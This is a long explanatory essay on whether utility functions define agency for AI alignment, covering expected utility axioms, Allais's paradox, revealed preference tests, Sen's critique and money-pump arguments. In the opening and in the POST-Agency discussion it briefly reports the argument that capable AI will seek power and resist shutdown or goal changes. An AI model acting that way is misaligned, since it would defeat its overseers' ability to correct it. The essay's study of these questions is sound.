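# Are Utility Functions an Adequate Definition of Agency for AI Alignment?

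## The question and the terms needed to follow it

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and economists and decision theorists use it to rank outcomes and gambles over them. An agent that always picks the option with the highest probability-weighted average utility is an expected utility maximiser. Both ideas matter in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as their designers and users intend, because many arguments about advanced AI assume that a capable enough machine will be an expected utility maximiser or will come to resemble one. The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023) writes in *There are no coherence theorems* that people then infer that such machines will probably acquire power and resources, and will fight attempts to shut them down or change their goals.

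Suppose someone tells an engineer that a future AI will "have a utility function". What has she learned about the AI, and does it help her predict its behavior or align it?

People mean different things when they say that an agent has a utility function. The forum post *What are we assuming about utility functions?* lists several hypotheses. One is that the first artificial general intelligence (a machine with roughly human abilities across most tasks) will behave as if it maximises some utility function. Another is that machines will approach this ideal later, once they are well beyond human level. A third is that utility functions are often a useful model of human preferences, even though humans in some experiments hardly seem goal-directed. In *Contra "Strong Coherence"*, the pseudonymous writer DragonGod doubts a much stronger claim, that a system's decisions approximately maximise the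 expected value of one fixed utility function over states of the world.

The loosest usage is Eckersley's. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* treats value functions, objective functions, loss functions, reward functions and preference orderings as equivalents of utility functions, and describes them all as a central tool of machine learning. On that usage, an engineer who is told that her machine has a utility function learns almost nothing, since she presumably trained it with a loss function herself. When Ngo and Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers who disagree about much of this, debated alignment in writing, Ngo listed what Yudkowsky means by utility functions among the topics they still had to explore.

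### Preferences, lotteries and utilities

A preference is a comparison between two options. Thornley defines the terms for preferences using a single relation, "at least as preferred as". For example, a machine that trades fruit strictly prefers an orange to an apple if the orange is at least as preferred as the apple, but not vice versa. It is indifferent between them if each is at least as preferred as the other.

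The relation can also hold in neither direction, which Thornley calls a preferential gap. Adding a small bonus to one option helps distinguish a gap from indifference. If an agent is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars, it will prefer whichever pot gets an extra dollar. But an agent with a preferential gap between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still prefer neither when a dollar is added to the egg. The completeness axiom rules out such gaps by requiring that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.

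A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, the probabilities summing to one. The numbers for the stall come from Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, where an apple is worth 1, an orange 2 and a plum 0.5. The stallholder asks for one apple and offers a coin toss in return, with an orange on heads and three plums on tails. The expected utility of the toss is

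½ × 2 + ½ × (3 × 0.5) = 1.75,

against 1 for keeping the apple, so an expected utility maximiser trades.

In this case either prize beats the apple, so the choice doesn't depend on an average. If the tails prize is only a single plum, the average matters. The toss is now worth ½ × 2 + ½ × 0.5 = 1.25, and the machine still trades, although half the time it will end up with something it likes less than the apple. A second machine values an orange at only 1.2 and has the same other values. It ranks the three fruits in the same order, but it values the toss at 0.85 and keeps the apple. Utilities therefore contain more information than a ranking. Their scale and zero point are arbitrary, though, because multiplying every utility by 9.2, or adding a million to the utility of every outcome, leaves all the choices unchanged.

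In this debate, an agent's preferences or choices are coherent if they are consistent with maximising the expectation of some utility function. Yudkowsky illustrates incoherence with a trader called Alice, who starts with eight apples and one orange. She trades eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples, and finishes with five apples and one orange. If she values apples at all, she would have done better not to trade, however much she values oranges. Alice followed a dominated strategy, which is a course of action for which some available alternative is never worse and sometimes better by the agent's own standards. A money pump exploits such a weakness through a series of trades that the agent finds individually acceptable but that leave it with less than it had at the start.

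### States, trajectories and policies

A single choice between lotteries captures little about a machine that acts over time, so suppose the stall runs for two rounds and then closes. In the first round, the machine has an apple and can keep it or trade it for the original toss, which gives either an orange or three plums. In the second, if the machine took the toss, it can keep its prize or swap it for an apple.

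A state is a snapshot of the world at one moment, here the round and the fruit in hand. A trajectory is a complete sequence of states and actions, such as apple, toss, three plums, swap, apple. This stall allows five trajectories. A policy specifies what the machine would do in every situation, including situations that never arise. Here the machine has three yes-or-no choices (whether to toss, whether to swap an orange, and whether to swap the plums), so there are eight possible policies. If the machine tosses and gets heads, an observer sees two of its choices but not what it would have done with plums. If it keeps its apple at the start, she sees only one choice.

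An outcome is whatever the utility function assigns numbers to, and the definition leaves that choice open. If outcomes are the fruit in hand at closing time, the best policy is to toss and keep the prize, which is worth 1.75 on average. A machine that tosses and always swaps back is certain to get an apple, worth 1. Three of the five trajectories end with an apple, so a utility function over final states must score them equally. A utility function over trajectories could score them differently, for instance by giving a higher number to the one in which the machine never trades. Richard Ngo's *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) strongly emphasises whether an argument about coherent behaviour refers to states or trajectories.

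The standard mathematical model for such problems is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a numerical reward for each step. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. At the stall, the probability of an orange after a toss is ½, and the reward could be zero until closing time and then equal the value of the fruit.

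### Reward in training, and what is inside the machine

In theory, the reward in a Markov decision process serves as a utility function, because a solution is defined as a policy that collects as much reward as possible. When a real system is trained, however, the reward is a signal that the training algorithm uses to adjust the system's internal settings, so that behaviour which scored well becomes more frequent. A loss function is similar, but it measures error, and training reduces it. Reward and loss are both part of the training procedure, whereas a preference ordering, which Eckersley puts in the same list, is supposed to describe the trained system.

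Suppose a trainer scores the fruit machine with the values above, and training works perfectly. Training could produce a machine that estimates what each option is worth and takes the better one, or a machine that just follows the rule "toss, then keep". Both earn 1.75 on average, and both keep behaving the same way if the trainer stops giving rewards. But if the stallholder replaces the three plums with nothing and the orange with a single plum, the machine that compares options keeps its apple, while the machine with the rule still tosses.

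A behavioural definition of agency refers only to what a system does or would do, while a cognitive definition refers to how it works inside, such as whether it plans. The fruit machines show that the two definitions can give different answers when the behavioural one covers only what an observer has seen so far. A behavioural definition that includes hypothetical choices would reveal this particular difference if somebody thought to test for it.

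Yudkowsky's argument is behavioural in this sense. His example is Robert, a hospital administrator who spends a budget to save as many lives as possible. Robert accepts every option that costs less than $500,000 per life and rejects every option that costs more than $600,000, and no options fall in between. A price of $510,000 per life fits his choices, and so does $590,000. Yudkowsky claims only that Robert's outward behaviour looks as if he had a price. Robert may never have thought of one, and may consider it taboo to do so.

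In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Katja Grace (2021) treats coherence as depending partly on the preferences and beliefs an actor actually has. An observer could therefore interpret a system's behaviour as consistent even if the system is internally incoherent. Grace concedes that it is unclear what inside a creature should count as a preference.

### Four tests of a definition

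Most people in this dispute want to define goal-directedness, the intuitive property of acting to bring about certain results across varied circumstances. Their criticisms of each other's definitions yield four tests that any definition should pass.

An adequate definition of agency should exclude some systems. The reason, as Grace gives it when setting out the case she goes on to criticise, is that plenty of behaviour poses no dire risk to humanity, so a concept of goal-directedness that is consistent with any behaviour cannot be what makes AI dangerous.

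A definition of agency should also predict behaviour in new situations. Ngo objected in 2020 that the utility framework does not constrain anyone's expectations about powerful AI. Grace thinks critics demand too much here, since a definition can be informative without ruling out any behaviour, as long as it makes some behaviour more probable. That seems like the right reading of the test, but the definition must still meet it in cases nobody has yet observed.

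The definition has to apply to real systems, which have limited knowledge and computing power. Yudkowsky himself grants that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation in complicated problems. Limited knowledge can affect even a simple choice between fruits. A machine offered the coin toss for an orange or a single plum might wrongly give heads a probability of one in ten. It would then value the toss at 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.65, which is less than the value of its apple, and refuse. Someone who sees only the refusal cannot tell whether the machine assigns a low probability to heads or a low value to oranges.

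Finally, the definition should tell a designer what to change. Ngo objects to planning the design of an AI in terms of utilities because the word leaves out the concepts, instincts and desires that goals seem to consist of. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) offers a definition that gives trainers something to aim for, whether or not the proposal works. It proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, and argues that such agents, given some further conditions, would stay useful without resisting shutdown.

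### Five cases and the order of the debate

The same few examples come up throughout the literature, or press on it from outside:

- A thermostat turns a heater on below a set temperature and off above it, which is about the least that anyone could call pursuing a goal.
- A robot twitches and does nothing else, with no regard for what follows.
- A traveller pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco, where she is $150 poorer.
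- A person refuses money because it would be dishonourable to take it, and a larger sum does not help.
- A language model produces text in response to text, and by 2025, as Thornley notes, such systems could also use a computer by clicking, typing, searching and scrolling.

In his 2017 version of the coherence argument, Yudkowsky claimed that an agent that avoids dominated strategies will look from the outside as if it maximises expected utility. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied in 2018 that any behaviour can be described as maximising expected utility for some utility function. Ngo largely sided with Shah in February 2019, though he later added a note that he was rethinking the two definitions he had used. In 2020 he tried describing agency by a set of cognitive traits instead. Grace answered Shah in March 2021 that coherence still exerts pressure on systems whose inner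 preferences conflict. In 2023 Thornley denied that the theorems behind the original argument exist. LessWrong's *Coherence Arguments* index page also lists a later post by John Wentworth and David Lorell, "A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem".

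## How a utility function is derived from preferences or choices

The fruit stall example started with numbers, such as 2 for an orange, and derived the machine's choices from them. Decision theorists mostly work in the other direction. They start from an agent's preferences, check whether they meet a few conditions, and then prove that some set of numbers fits them.

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published the best-known result of this kind in 1944. Their agent has preferences over lotteries, and those preferences must satisfy four axioms, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out in roughly this form:

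- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as preferred as B, and B is at least as preferred as C, then A is at least as preferred as C.
- Continuity: if the agent ranks B between A and C, there is some probability at which it is indifferent between getting B for certain and a lottery that gives A with that probability and C otherwise.
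- Independence: if A is at least as preferred as B, then a lottery that gives A with some probability and C otherwise is at least as preferred as one that gives B with the same probability and C otherwise.

None of these four axioms refers to utility. The theorem states that an agent's preferences satisfy all four if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent ranks all lotteries by their expected utility.

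People have doubted each of the axioms. Completeness seems doubtful when the options are very different, such as making two more people literate and letting two more people live to sixty. The usual defence of transitivity is the money-pump argument. Many people say they would not risk their lives for ten dollars at any odds, which seems to violate continuity, but they would presumably cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, even though crossing carries a small risk of death.

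With a finite set of options, completeness and transitivity are enough for a ranking, and any numbers that preserve the ranking can serve as utilities. But averages of these numbers can't reliably rank gambles. An even chance of prizes numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, while an even chance of prizes numbered 0 and 5 averages 2.5. Changing the top prize's number from 5 to 10 keeps the prizes in the same order but raises the second average to 5, above the first. Continuity and independence make the distances between the numbers meaningful.

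### Building the scale by hand

Bring three new fruits to the stall: a melon (A), a pear (B) and a lemon (C), which the machine ranks in that order. Set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0. Now offer the machine a choice between the pear and a lottery that gives the melon with probability p and the lemon otherwise. If p is 0.99 it takes the lottery, and if p is 0.1 it takes the pear. By continuity there is a crossover somewhere in between. Suppose the machine is indifferent when the melon has a 70% chance and the lemon 30%. Then

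u(B) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

So far we have used 0.7 only to record one answer, but independence lets us use it to predict choices the machine hasn't faced yet. Consider a coin toss between the pear and the lemon. The machine is indifferent between the pear and the 70/30 lottery, so we can replace the pear with that lottery without making the toss better or worse. The toss then gives a half chance of the 70/30 lottery and a half chance of the lemon, which comes to a 35% chance of the melon and a 65% chance of the lemon. (The theorem assumes that agents treat a lottery over lotteries as equivalent to the simple lottery with the same final chances.) The machine should therefore turn down the toss for a 40% chance of the melon and a 60% chance of the lemon.

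The same substitution reduces any lottery over the three fruits to a lottery over melons and lemons, and the machine picks the one with the higher chance of a melon. This argument is most of the proof. It also shows why a utility function can be informative, since one indifference point is enough to predict the machine's choices among infinitely many lotteries, to the extent that its preferences satisfy the axioms.

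As with apples and oranges, the zero and the unit are arbitrary. If we set u(A) = 5 and u(C) = 1 instead, the pear must have a utility of 3.8, which is 70% of the way from 1 to 5. A utility of 3 would imply that the machine is indifferent at a 50% chance of the melon, but it is indifferent at 70%. The utility function is therefore unique once we have chosen a zero and a unit.

The numbers therefore don't measure how much an agent cares in absolute terms. Two people who are both indifferent at 70% get the same utilities, even if the options range from hellish to wonderful for one person and are all slightly disappointing for the other.

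### Deriving probabilities as well

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries specify the probability of each outcome. That suits a coin toss, but a mountaineer deciding whether to try for a summit has to supply her own probability of bad weather. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage published a theorem that derives both probabilities and utilities from preferences alone.

Savage's options are acts, and an act assigns an outcome to every way the world might turn out. Offering an agent the same prize on different events shows which event it considers more likely. In the earlier example, a machine refused a coin toss, and an observer could not tell whether it thought heads unlikely or didn't value oranges much. If she knows that it prefers an orange to nothing, she can offer it a choice between an orange if the coin lands heads and an orange if it lands tails. If it picks tails, it must consider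 heads less likely than tails, however much it values an orange. To measure the probability it gives heads, she can offer it a choice between an orange on heads and an orange if one particular ticket is drawn out of ten. The machine that gave heads a probability of one in ten would be indifferent, provided it considers the ten tickets equally likely, which she can check with more bets.

Savage needs six axioms to make this work in general. The first combines completeness and transitivity. The second, the sure-thing principle, is closely related to independence. It requires the agent to ignore, when comparing two acts, any circumstances in which they have the same outcome. The third and fourth separate beliefs from desires. How much the agent likes an outcome must not depend on the circumstances in which it occurs, and the size of a prize must not affect which event the agent would rather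 bet on. The last two are technical conditions requiring that the agent not be indifferent between everything and that there be events of arbitrarily small probability. An agent that satisfies all six behaves as if it maximised expected utility with a single probability function and a utility function that is unique up to the choice of zero and unit.

This result requires Savage's agent to have preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to circumstances, including an act that leads to a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains. Nobody can choose that act, so no record of choices could contain a preference about it. Richard Jeffrey's 1965 theory avoids such impossible acts, but it loses uniqueness, so the same preferences can fit two probability functions that disagree even about which of two things is more likely.

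### A test of independence

The French economist Maurice Allais designed a pair of choices in the early 1950s that leads many people to violate independence. In the encyclopedia's version, someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets:

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
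| L4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer L2 to L1 and also prefer L3 to L4. In the first pair, they don't want to risk getting nothing when they could have $2,400 for sure. In the second, they will probably get nothing anyway, so they choose the bigger prize. In both pairs, the riskier lottery is worth $9 more on average.

To see the conflict, set the utility of $0 at zero. Preferring L2 to L1 means that

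u(2,400) > 0.33 × u(2,500) + 0.66 × u(2,400),

and therefore 0.34 × u(2,400) > 0.33 × u(2,500). But preferring L3 to L4 means that 0.33 × u(2,500) > 0.34 × u(2,400). No assignment of utilities to sums of money satisfies both, however cautious the person is. Someone who is cautious enough to take L2 should also take L4. The last column of the table shows why independence requires this. Within each pair the two lotteries pay the same on tickets 35–100, and once we cover up that column, L1 is identical to L3 and L2 to L4.

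Some decision theorists conclude that the people in Allais's example are making a mistake. Others redescribe the outcomes, so that winning nothing after turning down a sure $2,400 counts as worse than just winning nothing. A third group changes the theory, as Lara Buchak did in 2013 when she replaced the sure-thing principle with a weaker axiom and added a function for how willing a person is to risk something bad for a chance of something good. Her theory permits the common pattern of choices. The people who choose this way don't seem confused, and their reasons are easy to follow. So an agent can apparently have definite and intelligible preferences without being an expected utility maximiser, at least if outcomes are sums of money.

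### From preferences to purchases

Nobody can observe a preference directly, so in 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed a test that economists could run on shopping records. A buyer who chooses one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another reveals that she prefers the first. She should not then choose the second when she could afford the first. Echenique (2019), in *New developments in revealed preference theory*, credits the work from Samuelson to Sydney Afriat's 1967 theorem with giving empirical meaning to the hypothesis that consumers are rational.

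Let (1,4) stand for one apple and four oranges. In the first week an apple costs 1 coin and an orange 2, and the buyer takes (1,4) for 9 coins. She could have had (4,1) for 6 coins, and with the other 3 she could have added an apple and an orange, making (5,2). In the second week the prices are the other way round. She now takes (4,1) for 9 coins, when (1,4) would have cost 6 and (2,5) would have cost 9. If she always likes more fruit better than less, any utility function that explains her purchases must satisfy

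U(1,4) ≥ U(5,2) > U(4,1) ≥ U(2,5) > U(1,4),

which is impossible. Each week she has loaded up on whichever fruit was expensive.

Longer records can contain longer cycles, in which one bundle is preferred to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out such cycles, whatever their length. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) defines a purchase as revealed preferred to every bundle that cost no more at the time, and strictly revealed preferred to every bundle that cost less. A record violates GARP if a chain of these relations leads from a bundle back to itself with at least one strict step. A buyer who maximises an increasing utility function never violates GARP. Afriat proved the converse, that if a finite record satisfies GARP, some continuous, concave and strictly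 increasing utility function explains every purchase in it.

His theorem comes with a recipe. For each purchase t, look for a number u_t and a positive number λ_t such that, for every pair of purchases s and t,

u_s ≤ u_t + λ_t × (the extra cost of bundle s at the prices of purchase t).

For our buyer the extra cost is −3 in both directions. That gives u_2 ≤ u_1 − 3λ_1 and u_1 ≤ u_2 − 3λ_2, and these can't both hold while the λs are positive. Now suppose she had instead bought (4,1) in the first week, when apples were cheap, and (1,4) in the second, spending 6 coins each time. Both extra costs become +3, and we can set each u to 0 and each λ to 1. With x apples and y oranges, the recipe then gives the utility function

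U(x, y) = the smaller of x + 2y − 6 and 2x + y − 6.

Both purchases score exactly 0, and nothing else she could buy with her 6 coins scores higher. This is a valid utility function for this buyer, though it seems unlikely that she thought of anything like it.

Two shopping trips can refute utility maximisation here because the economist makes two assumptions beforehand. The first is that more is better, or at least that there is always some slightly different bundle the buyer would prefer. Without such an assumption, as Dziewulski and colleagues point out, a constant utility function fits every possible record, since someone indifferent between all bundles may buy anything. The second is that the list of goods is fixed, so that an orange in the first week counts as the same good as an orange in the second. If the economist could list "oranges while oranges are expensive" as a separate good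 after seeing the data, the buyer's choices could be explained as a taste for expensive oranges, and nothing she bought would refute the theory.

Even when the goods are agreed in advance, some purchase records can't fail the test, because two budgets that don't cross never produce a violation. Failures can also be mild or severe, and Dziewulski and colleagues trace one way of grading them, by cost efficiency, to a 1973 paper by Afriat. In each week our buyer could have bought the bundle she passed up for two thirds of what she spent, so her failure is severe. The test requires only prices and purchases, and researchers have also run it on language models.

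### "As if" explanations and random shoppers

Critics complained that real people and firms don't make the calculations that this kind of economics attributes to them. Milton Friedman answered in 1953 that economists should judge a theory by its predictions, not by whether its assumptions are realistic. He argued that we can predict an expert billiard player's shots well by pretending that the player knows the mathematics of angles and collisions. Similarly, he said, leaves grow on a tree as if each had sought out the most sunlight, and firms act as if they maximised their expected returns, partly because those that fall too far short lose money and close.

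Friedman attached a condition to this argument. He held that a statement of where a hypothesis works is part of the hypothesis. The formula for objects falling in a vacuum, for example, works for a ball dropped from a roof but not for a feather. He also thought that the ordinary explanation of the leaves (sunlight makes them grow) was better than the one about seeking, because it belongs to a theory that covers many more cases. By Friedman's condition, an "as if" description of an AI system needs to state when it will hold. For example, the fruit machine that follows the rule "toss, then keep" acts as if it compared values only until the stallholder changes the prizes.

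In 1962 Gary Becker showed that a theory of rational choice can correctly predict demand even when shoppers don't choose rationally. Economists had treated the law of demand, that people buy less of a good when its price rises, as a consequence of rational choice. Becker imagined shoppers who divide their income between two goods by picking a random point on their budget line. *A Quick Look at Becker's Irrational Consumer* (Peck, 2006) derives the law for these shoppers in a few lines. A shopper with income I spends a random fraction α of it on a good with price p, and so buys αI/p units. The average purchase across many shoppers is the mean of α times I/p, which falls as p rises. If the mean is one half and everyone has 100 coins, the average shopper buys 12.5 units at a price of 4, 25 units at a price of 2, and 50 at a price of 1. Someone who maximised the square root of xy, where x and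 y are the quantities of the two goods, would buy exactly those amounts, although none of Becker's shoppers maximises anything.

A spreadsheet simulation in Peck (2004), *Teaching the Law of Downward Sloping Demand and Irrational Behavior*, shows that average purchases can rise as the price falls even when many individuals' purchases do not. Of the fourteen random shoppers whose purchases appear individually, eight bought less at a lower price at least once. Average purchases still rose from 14.5 to 22.7 to 42.6 units as the price fell from 4 to 2 to 1. In a stricter version, which adjusts incomes so that shoppers can still just afford their old bundle after a price change, the average violated Samuelson's axiom with ten shoppers but not with fifty.

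Becker thought his result helped the standard theory, because its main prediction would hold even if the critics were right that people do not maximise utility. Cosma Shalizi (2018), in *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)*, draws the opposite lesson and argues that the budget constraint alone produces the prediction, so economists who defend utility maximisation this way are keeping an assumption because it is superfluous. Moscati and Tubaro (2011), in *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory*, call the "as if" defence weak in several senses and argue that it has had a bad influence on the design of experiments.

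Israel Kirzner replied at the time that Becker had not really got rid of rationality, because his shoppers still take market prices as given (recounted in Langlois 2009, *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction*). An account of the market would also have to explain where those prices come from. Peck defends the rationality assumption on more practical grounds. Economists mostly want to know about averages, such as how far cigarette sales will fall if the price goes up by ten percent, and for that purpose rationality is a convenient summary whatever individuals are doing.

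Peck's defence seems fair for cigarettes. It helps much less with predicting what one particular machine will do, because the theory can be right about the average and wrong about every member of the group. However, Becker's result doesn't undermine Afriat's test when economists apply the test to one buyer at a time. Random shoppers fail it quite often if their budget lines cross.

### Sen's objection to consistency

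GARP is a condition on choices alone, so an economist can check it without knowing the buyer's reasons. This was its great attraction for Samuelson's followers. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues that the idea of judging consistency from choices alone is confused, because nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms.

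In his best-known example, a dinner guest politely takes nothing from a fruit basket that holds one apple, but takes an apple when the basket holds two. Her choices violate α, a standard condition on choices from menus, which requires that someone who picks an item from a large menu also pick it from any smaller menu that still includes it. She takes a certain apple when there is another beside it and leaves the same apple when there isn't. The lecture slides *Utility Maximization 2* give the counterpart of Afriat's theorem for this setting, by which choices from a finite set of alternatives have a utility representation if and only if they satisfy α and a companion condition, β. Yet the guest's behaviour isn't odd once we know that she doesn't want to take the last apple.

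In another of Sen's examples, the menu itself carries information. A man accepts a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea, but he stays at home if the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. Adding cocaine, which he would never take, changes his choice between tea and staying at home, because he learns from the offer what sort of household he would be visiting.

Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, try to reconcile these cases with the standard theory. They add a list of pairs, each consisting of a menu and an item that a norm forbids choosing from it. A choice then counts as rational if the chosen item is at least as good as everything else on the menu that the norm permits. The norm "do not take the last apple" forbids choosing the apple when the only alternative is nothing, so the guest's choices fit an ordinary preference for apples. For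 the tea example, they instead suggest distinguishing the items on a menu from the consequences that the chooser cares about. "Tea in a house that is presumably free of cocaine" is a possible consequence of accepting the first invitation, but not the second.

Both repairs work, and Bossert and Suzumura prove exactly which choices are rational given a list of norms, but the list must be specified first.

 

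Bossert and Suzumura place no restrictions on how a norm comes about, so an economist who wrote the list after seeing the choices could excuse many violations. To use the list honestly, she has to know which norms the guest actually follows, which is the kind of outside knowledge Sen said she would need. Bossert and Suzumura therefore preserve the mathematics but concede most of Sen's point.

In *Is the idea of purely internal consistency of choice bizarre?* (2012), Sen applies his criticism to more than shopping. While granting that there are still pragmatic reasons to use independence and the sure-thing principle, he includes them among the conditions that need a reference to something outside the choices themselves. For example, whether the choices in Allais's problem are inconsistent depends on whether the person cares only about money or also about having given up a guaranteed gain.

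### Utility as a summary or as a cause

Sen's argument leaves open what a preference is. On the revealed preference view, a preference is just a pattern in what an agent chooses or would choose. Completeness is then automatically satisfied, because an agent that faces two options always ends up doing something. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists instead take a preference to be a judgment that explains the choice. On this view completeness is a real restriction, because an agent may not have made such a judgment about some pairs of options.

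The same question arises for utility. On one reading of the theorems, a utility function is a compact summary of an agent's preferences. It can still be useful for prediction, as in the example of the 35% chance of a melon, but it can't explain why the agent prefers the pear to the lemon, because we derived the utilities from that preference. On the other reading, something inside the agent corresponds to the utilities and causes its choices.

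The mathematics supports only the first reading. According to a note in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, the probabilities and utilities in Savage's theorem need not be the agent's actual beliefs and desires. A quite different formula might fit the same preferences and match the agent's psychology better. In *Realism and representations in decision theory*, Elliott makes the related point about rival theories of choice under uncertainty that several representations can determine the same preferences without being psychologically equivalent.

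The note's reply is an inference to the best explanation. If an agent's preferences fit the expected utility formula neatly, the simplest explanation is that it has roughly those beliefs and desires. The strength of this inference depends on the alternative explanations. It is fairly convincing for a person who deliberates about her choices. For Friedman's leaves and Becker's average shopper, we already know of a better explanation that doesn't involve utilities.

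Two more machines at the stall show why the difference matters. The first stores a number for each fruit, multiplies these numbers by the probabilities and compares the totals. The second has a long table where a programmer has entered the right answer for every pair of lotteries that the stallholder might offer. Their choices are identical, so one utility function summarises both, but it causes the choices only in the first machine. To lower the value of oranges in the first machine, an engineer changes one number, and all the choices involving oranges shift together. In the second, she has to correct the table entry by entry, and if she misses a few, the machine's preferences may no longer fit any utility function.

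## Whether agents without a utility function are bound to lose

An engineer who corrects only some entries in that table could leave her machine preferring an orange to a plum, a plum to an apple, and an apple to an orange. No utility function fits these preferences. Yudkowsky thinks that such a machine will in some circumstances give something up and get nothing for it, and that the processes that make machines powerful will tend to remove this kind of waste.

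*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* deals mainly with the waste. Yudkowsky makes the rest of the case in Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, written for the same online encyclopedia. The argument has three premises:

1. An agent with incoherent preferences or beliefs will follow a dominated strategy in some situations.
2. Strong and general optimisation removes dominated behaviour if a better alternative is cheap to find.
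3. Any incoherence that humans can predict in advance is cheap to find.

He concludes that highly optimised agents will appear coherent to us. Optimisation here means any process that selects for better performance, including evolution, neural network training, and an AI's changes to its own code.

### How incoherence costs money

The traveller who rides in circles prefers San Jose to San Francisco, Berkeley to San Jose, and San Francisco to Berkeley. A utility function would have to satisfy

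u(San Jose) > u(San Francisco) > u(Berkeley) > u(San Jose),

which is impossible. Suppose she starts in San Francisco with $400 and will pay $50 for each move she likes. After one lap she has $250, and after two she has $100. Two more rides leave her in Berkeley with no money, unable to pay for the ride to San Francisco, which she would prefer.

The pump also works with tiny payments. In Yudkowsky's pizza version, the customer pays one cent to swap a mushroom slice for pineapple, then accepts two free swaps, first to onion and then back to mushroom. She ends up with her original slice and one cent less.

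A traveller who looks ahead can do better. Suppose she knows the driver will make exactly three offers. She can see that once in Berkeley she will pay to go home, so riding on from San Jose would leave her in San Francisco with $150 less. She would rather be in San Jose with $50 less, so she gets out there and pays for only one ride. Philosophers therefore usually want a money pump to work even on an agent that knows every offer in advance. In his 2022 book *Money-Pump Arguments*, Johan Gustafsson constructs a pump for violations of each of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms.

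Yudkowsky's money pump for the independence axiom uses a version of Allais's choices. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but they also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second pair is the first pair preceded by a coin toss, where heads means you get nothing. In the pump, a switch can be set to A, for the certain million, or B, for the 90% chance of $5 million. It starts at A, and a coin toss in one minute will decide whether you play at all. Before the toss, you prefer the 45% chance of $5 million, so you pay a cent to move the switch to B. The coin lands tails. Now you prefer the certain million, so you pay another cent to move the switch back. You would have been two cents better off leaving it alone. If the coin had landed heads, you would still have lost the first cent, which you paid to change a gamble you never played.

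Someone might answer that she values the feeling of certainty. Yudkowsky agrees that people have this feeling and that it can matter, but he doubts that a minute of comfort is worth much when millions of dollars or human lives are at stake.

Beliefs can also be incoherent. Suppose an agent gives heads a probability of 60% and tails a probability of 70%. Offer it 0.8 apples if the coin lands heads and 0.8 apples if it lands tails, in exchange for one apple. By its own calculation the offer is worth

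0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples,

so it accepts and loses a fifth of an apple whatever happens.

Yudkowsky says in a footnote that these examples are intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist, not proofs. He thinks the real argument for expected utility is the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which he admits he can't reduce to a simple demonstration.

### Who decides that it is a loss?

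It isn't obvious that the traveller has lost anything from her own point of view. She paid three times, and each time she got a move she wanted. Grace points out that people who pay to fly somewhere and then pay to fly home wouldn't worry if the airline boasted of having money-pumped them, because they wanted the trip.

Incoherent preferences about money make the problem worse. Suppose a trader is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. She is willing to swap $2 for an apple and then the apple for $1, losing a dollar. But she is just as willing to swap $1 for an apple and then the apple for $2, gaining a dollar. Her trades imply that $1 and $2 are worth the same to her, which makes her valuation of anything else with a price inconsistent too. If a loaf of bread is worth $2, it is worth one apple and also two apples. Her own valuations therefore give her no more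 reason to become more coherent than to become less coherent.

Arbital avoids this difficulty by assuming that the traveller has coherent preferences about money and is incoherent only about cities. Yudkowsky suggests that readers who ask why it is bad for a cent to change hands think of the cent as time spent passing pizza slices around, which the agent could have used for something else it wanted. Both answers assume that some of the agent's preferences are coherent and use those to criticise the rest. That assumption seems fair for most people and probably for most useful machines, but it doesn't hold for an agent that is incoherent about everything.

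For an AI, however, someone else often judges whether its choices are wasteful. The programmers may not want to pay for circular taxi rides, regardless of the machine's own preferences. A training process that scores the machine on the money it has left will make such rides less frequent, even if the machine never registers a loss. The second premise therefore requires an optimiser that measures what is being wasted, not an agent that regrets its choices. So the coherence we should expect depends on what the optimiser measures.

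### What strong optimisation would remove

According to Arbital, a machine can become rational without anyone setting out to make it so, provided that particular cases of incoherence cause clear losses and something selects against those losses. A goal-seeking agent would prefer to stop losing money, and both reinforcement learning and evolution would favour behaviour that wastes less. An agent clever enough to study the coherence theorems might also see the general pattern and fix all the cases at once.

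The third premise is needed because no real agent can be perfectly coherent. Suppose B is a lemma that makes a theorem A much easier to prove. An agent asked about A alone may think it unlikely to be true. If the agent is then asked about "A and B", B might show it how to prove A, and it may give the pair a higher probability than it gave A alone. This seems to violate probability theory, since two claims can't be more likely to be true together than either is alone.

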